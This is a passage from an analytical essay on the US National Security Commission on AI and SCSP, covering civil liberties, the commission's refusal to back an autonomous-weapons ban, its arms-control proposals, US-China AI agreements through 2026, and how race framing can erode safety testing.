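Parts of the programme later appeared in government policy, though this does not prove that the commission was the source. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued under President Biden, called for risk assessments before agencies deploy high-impact systems. It also prohibited some uses, a step the commission had not proposed. The framework gave individuals no rights they could enforce in court.

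The oversight board became weaker in 2025, when President Trump pressed its three Democratic members to resign, leaving a single Republican. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the one-member board endorsed a surveillance law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, which can sweep up Americans' messages too. The commission had relied on the board as one of its main safeguards, though it is not to blame for the board's weakening.

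### The democratic model and SCSP's view of regulation

Schmidt told Congress in March 2021 that the United States must answer "digital authoritarianism" with a democratic model of AI use, and that citizens' trust depended on it. The commission thus treated civil liberties as part of the competition with China rather than a constraint on it. Winters replies that AI does not become democratic "just because it's built in America or by Americans". The two positions overlap, since the commissioners themselves wrote that democratic principles "do not uphold themselves", which is an argument for rules. They disagreed with EPIC about whether Congress should set limits before or during agencies' widespread adoption of the technology.

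Bajraktari favoured rapid adoption of AI. In his letter in the final report, he recalled working with members of Congress "to accelerate our government's adoption of AI for national security purposes". After the report came out, he said the commission would focus on getting specific proposals into the next defence authorisation act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Neither statement shows that he opposed the civil-liberties recommendations.

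Winters also made the harshest charge against SCSP on this subject, writing in April 2022 that one of its blog posts had attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". Winters quotes only those words, which are too few to show whether the post dismissed regulation in general or one particular kind.

SCSP has taken a more moderate line elsewhere. In a chapter on AI governance, it warns that heavy regulation would reduce investment and slow adoption, but that moving fast where real harm is possible could injure people and provoke a backlash. It wants regulators to weigh benefits against harms for each use. In 2023, it published a framework with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory for identifying highly consequential AI uses, in line with Bajraktari's advice to the Senate that year.

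This position on regulation is more demanding than Winters's quotation suggests. But identifying the most consequential uses does not settle which of them the government should forbid, and weighing harms against benefits case by case would allow any use whose benefits seem large enough. EPIC wanted some uses, such as secret profiling, banned regardless of their benefits.

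## Whether the race framing crowds out safety and arms control

The commission did not ask Congress to prohibit any use of AI at home, and it would not support a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Campaigners attributed its refusal to support a ban to the race framing. But the chapter of the final report that rejects the ban also contains several arms-control proposals, and the United States and China have since agreed to measures similar to two of them. The commissioners were willing to negotiate limits with China but much less willing to recommend precautions that would slow the Pentagon down.

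### The refusal to support a ban

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of NSCAI's final report, argues that autonomous weapons can be lawful. The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, and better target recognition could help them do so. The commissioners cite a study that traced about half of the incidents in which American forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to mistaken identification. They hold that a commander who authorises an attack remains accountable for it even if the machine completes the remaining steps alone. A weapon operating for a long time in a city might need fresh authorisation more often than one under the sea. But they warn that requiring a human to approve every step could push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

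They trusted the Pentagon to make these judgements. Under a 2012 directive, senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before troops receive it. Russia and China had published nothing equivalent.

The commissioners opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons for three main reasons. States had discussed the weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could check compliance, because inspectors would need short-notice access to the code in countries' weapons, which states are unlikely to allow. Promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey international law. The commissioners left open the possibility of regulating particular types of weapon if compliance became verifiable.

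Robert Work, the vice chairman, made a stronger claim when the commission discussed its draft in January 2021. He expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than soldiers and said it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", according to The Independent's *AI weapon development is a 'moral imperative', says US panel*. Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, objected that the commission's focus on matching Chinese and Russian investments "only serves to encourage arms races". When the final report appeared in March, the campaign's spokesman, Noel Sharkey, predicted "grave violations of international law", according to the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. Neither Wareham's nor Sharkey's short comment addresses verification.

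The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gave a more precise reply in Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, and so does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where. The law requires people to weigh the risk to civilians in each attack, which is hard to do without that knowledge. Systems that learn what to target make this harder, because even their developers may be unable to explain how the systems behave. The ICRC wanted strict limits on the types of autonomous weapon and the situations in which armies use them, with humans able to supervise them and switch them off. It also used Work's phrase to argue the opposite, suggesting that there may be a moral imperative to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly.

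The ICRC and the commission were closer than the public argument suggested. Both wanted tighter human control where there are more civilians, and the ICRC was not asking states to give up every autonomous weapon. They disagreed about whether national procedures were enough. The ICRC thought they were not, but in 2021 it would have accepted internationally agreed policy standards or best practices. It now calls for new legally binding rules. ICRC (2026) notes that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians, but warns that states are loosening the limits on where and against what they use them.

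### What the commission proposed instead

The commissioners wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They also wanted it to add AI to its existing talks with Russia on strategic security and to start similar talks with China, which had resisted such talks for nearly a decade. They proposed common standards with allies and research on stopping the spread of autonomous weapons.

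They also wanted research on verification, since they thought binding limits would be impossible without it. One idea was for weapons to produce tamper-proof records of their actions, which foreign inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. For the talks, they proposed an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave near each other, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

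The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify the nuclear pledges either, but thought the pledges could still help, because a country that trusts its rivals to keep humans in charge of launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. This reasoning fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. The commissioners called it a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each side does better by building the dangerous system whatever the other does, so an unverified promise changes nothing.

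This difference could explain why they sought an unverifiable promise about nuclear weapons but rejected one about autonomous weapons. Hardly anyone wants a machine to start a nuclear war, but autonomous weapons were said to offer "substantial military and even humanitarian benefit", so a rival would have a reason to cheat. The position is consistent, but it is a better argument against a total ban than against the ICRC's narrower limits, which would let armies keep using such weapons against missiles and ships.

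Some of the commission's proposals resemble advice from arms-control experts who met its representatives on 24 November 2020 in a discussion organised by the Arms Control Association. The experts feared that automated command systems on both sides could escalate a battle faster than people could follow, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, reports that they asked for human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons, automated "tripwires" that would stop a system from escalating without human approval, and talks with Russia and China. He found all of these in the commission's report "in one form or another". Klare is credible on this point because he also thought the report had a Cold War character.

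The commission did weaken some of the requests. It listed tripwires as something the three countries could agree to install, but did not tell the Pentagon to install them first. It reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans but favoured AI in early warning, partly to catch false alarms. If Russia and China refused to make the nuclear pledge, the commission recommended that Washington mount an international campaign to condemn them, so even this proposal could serve the competition.

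### What became of the proposals

China made the nuclear commitment in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that people, not machines, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the two countries had never made such a statement before. The commitment closely matches the commission's proposal, though this does not show that the commission caused it. The commitment has no means of verification, and Russia was not a party to it.

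After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the Trump administration and the Chinese government announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as having no major breakthroughs, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

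Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applies the agreement to "any military decisions", and later says that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the second version, a weapon could still choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation, which is close to what the commission defended in 2021.

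The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting.

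These agreements count against the claim that talk of a race makes diplomacy impossible. Bessent called for American laboratories to keep their lead and saw no conflict between that and the agreement. But all the commitments so far are political statements or communication channels, and none is known to have stopped either country from building a weapon.

### How a race can make both sides less safe

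Competition can damage safety even while diplomats are talking. Suppose two countries are developing similar military systems, and another year of testing would make each system much more reliable. Both can take the year if coming second would do them little harm, but if each believes that whoever moves first will keep the lead, both will deploy early. Each then sees the other hurrying and, because outsiders find it harder to judge AI than to count ships or tanks, may mistake haste for a breakthrough and cut its own testing further. Both end up with weapons that are more likely to fail, and neither gains a lasting lead.

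Race framing matters because it makes coming second seem worse. The commission's claim that AI rewards whoever moves first has that effect, whether or not it is true.

In September 2020, while the commission was still writing its report, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence warned it about this danger. Their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) said the United States should invest in AI and keep its commercial and military edge, but should not let the pursuit of advantage "drive reckless innovation". The paper cited a war game run by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A war game is limited evidence about real armies, but there was little experience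 of real conflicts between such systems to draw on.

The three organisations also objected to particular sentences in the commission's 2019 interim report. The commissioners acknowledged a tension between fielding AI quickly and making sure it worked safely, then wrote that "we must not allow technical hurdles to serve as excuses for inaction". The organisations worried that political and military incentives would favour speed. The table compares their main requests on military AI with the chapter on autonomous weapons.

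| Request in September 2020 | Position in chapter 4 of the final report |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of AI that controls highly destructive weapons, nuclear ones in particular | Only humans should authorise nuclear use; for other weapons, the form of human judgement can vary |
| Talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies | Talks with Russia and China about AI and the risk of escalation |
| More emergency communication lines and rules for rapid de-escalation | An incidents agreement and tripwires, as possible subjects for those talks |
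| An executive order on autonomous weapons, and a study of international limits, including a ban | No new order; the commissioners endorse Pentagon policy and oppose a global ban |
| Incentives in the Pentagon that put safety ahead of speed | No proposal |
| Tests that account for rare but catastrophic failures, with outside review | Existing procedures are capable of ensuring safe weapons; chapter 7 recommends improvements to testing |

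The commissioners accepted many proposals that also required Russia and China to act, but few that would have restrained only the Pentagon. This is the best evidence that the race framing crowded out safety and arms control. But the commissioners may simply have believed that the Pentagon's procedures were good, as they wrote, and Congress had told them to look for ways to maintain an American advantage.

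The commissioners did understand how racing erodes safety. In chapter 4 they warn that states may feel pressure to field untested systems and to design weapons that react too quickly for human oversight. But the warning comes in a passage about the shortcomings of Russia and China. The commissioners do not explain why American forces, which they wanted to be "AI-ready" by 2025, would not face the same pressure.

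### Whether China is in the same race

Other critics have challenged the idea of a race itself. A month after the commission's interim report, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the framing "both wrong and counterproductive" in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They argued that machine learning is a collection of methods with many uses, from recognising objects to composing music, so it is unclear what a country would have to do to win. They also argued that a country that sees AI as an arms race will be less willing to share data and software, even for work on climate change or pandemics.

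They still wanted the United States to stay ahead in military AI, and they praised the commission for proposing talks with China and Russia, which they felt had received too little attention. One of their reasons now looks weaker, because they expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to weapons for the foreseeable future, and progress since then has been much faster than that suggests. Their question about what winning means is still a good one, because the answer determines how much safety a country should give up to win.

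Later critics have developed the argument, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who returned to the subject with co-authors in 2026. They argue that Chinese policy puts more weight on spreading AI through the economy than on being first to build general AI that could match people at most tasks. They also say the race story helps companies that want government contracts or lighter regulation. As with Schmidt's investments, a motive for telling the story does not make it false. The claim about Chinese policy matters more, because a country that fears losing a race to general AI may cut precautions to beat a rival that is pursuing something else.

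Chinese companies are competitive. At a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026, Sullivan said the United States led in the most advanced AI by about six months, largely because of better access to chips. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he said China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, the leading American designer, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. If those figures are roughly right, the commission's warning that China could catch up was reasonable, and Pascal and Hwang were too relaxed about the competition.

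However, a small gap in capability does not show what Beijing is trying to achieve. Bajraktari, who shared the stage with Sullivan, said that China takes a technology, builds it at home, scales it up and then sells it cheaply around the world, as it did with 5G, drones and solar panels. He saw the same strategy in the rapid spread of China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He meant this as a warning, and American companies have reason to worry, but he was describing a contest for markets and users. That is much closer to the critics' account of diffusion than to a race to build general AI. Losing such a contest could do the United States great harm, but skipping safety tests seems unlikely to help win it.

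Beijing's diplomacy does not settle the question either. China has moved from resisting formal talks to agreeing to them, and Xi has asked for cooperation on safety. But a government can say these things without committing to much, and one that is behind has a reason to say them, since it would benefit if its rival slowed down. Sullivan did not think China was ready for an agreement to slow the most advanced AI, though he expected some form of diplomacy to become unavoidable.

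### Bajraktari's answer

At Harvard, Bajraktari agreed that the United States was ahead in the most advanced models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". He wanted Washington to be more "aggressive" in working with allies to create "some kind of a common technology stack", a shared set of technologies they would all build on. Sullivan, who also wanted to preserve the American lead, warned that the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each side is so intent on winning that neither takes steps on safety. The Harvard Crimson does not report a reply from Bajraktari, but its story is short and he may have had one.

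A shared allied system could help with safety if the allies also agreed on how to test it, as the commission had recommended for weapons. It would not reassure China and might alarm it, since Beijing could see the system as an attempt to shut out Chinese companies. Bajraktari's proposal therefore addresses the fear of losing the competition without addressing the fear that the competition itself is dangerous.

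His earlier statements partly answer that second fear, and his record counts against the charge that he ignores safety or diplomacy. He told the Senate in 2023 that countries that balance innovation with safety will gain an advantage, and SCSP has warned that moving too fast can injure people and provoke a backlash. The commission whose staff he directed had proposed talks with China on both military AI and emerging technologies.

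But the argument that safety brings an advantage works only where the two go together, as when reliable products help a company keep its customers or reliable weapons help an army win battles. The argument is harder to apply when a precaution takes months and a rival may not wait. Neither Bajraktari, in his Senate argument, nor SCSP, in its warning about a backlash, explains how much of its lead a government should give up in such a case, or what it should offer China in return for similar restraint.

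A country that is six months ahead can spend some of that time on testing and still be first, which is a good safety argument for wanting a lead. If the race is as close as Bajraktari says, the United States has little time to spare for testing, and an agreement that both countries slow down becomes more valuable. His description of the race therefore supports Sullivan's case for diplomacy as well as his own case for moving faster with allies.
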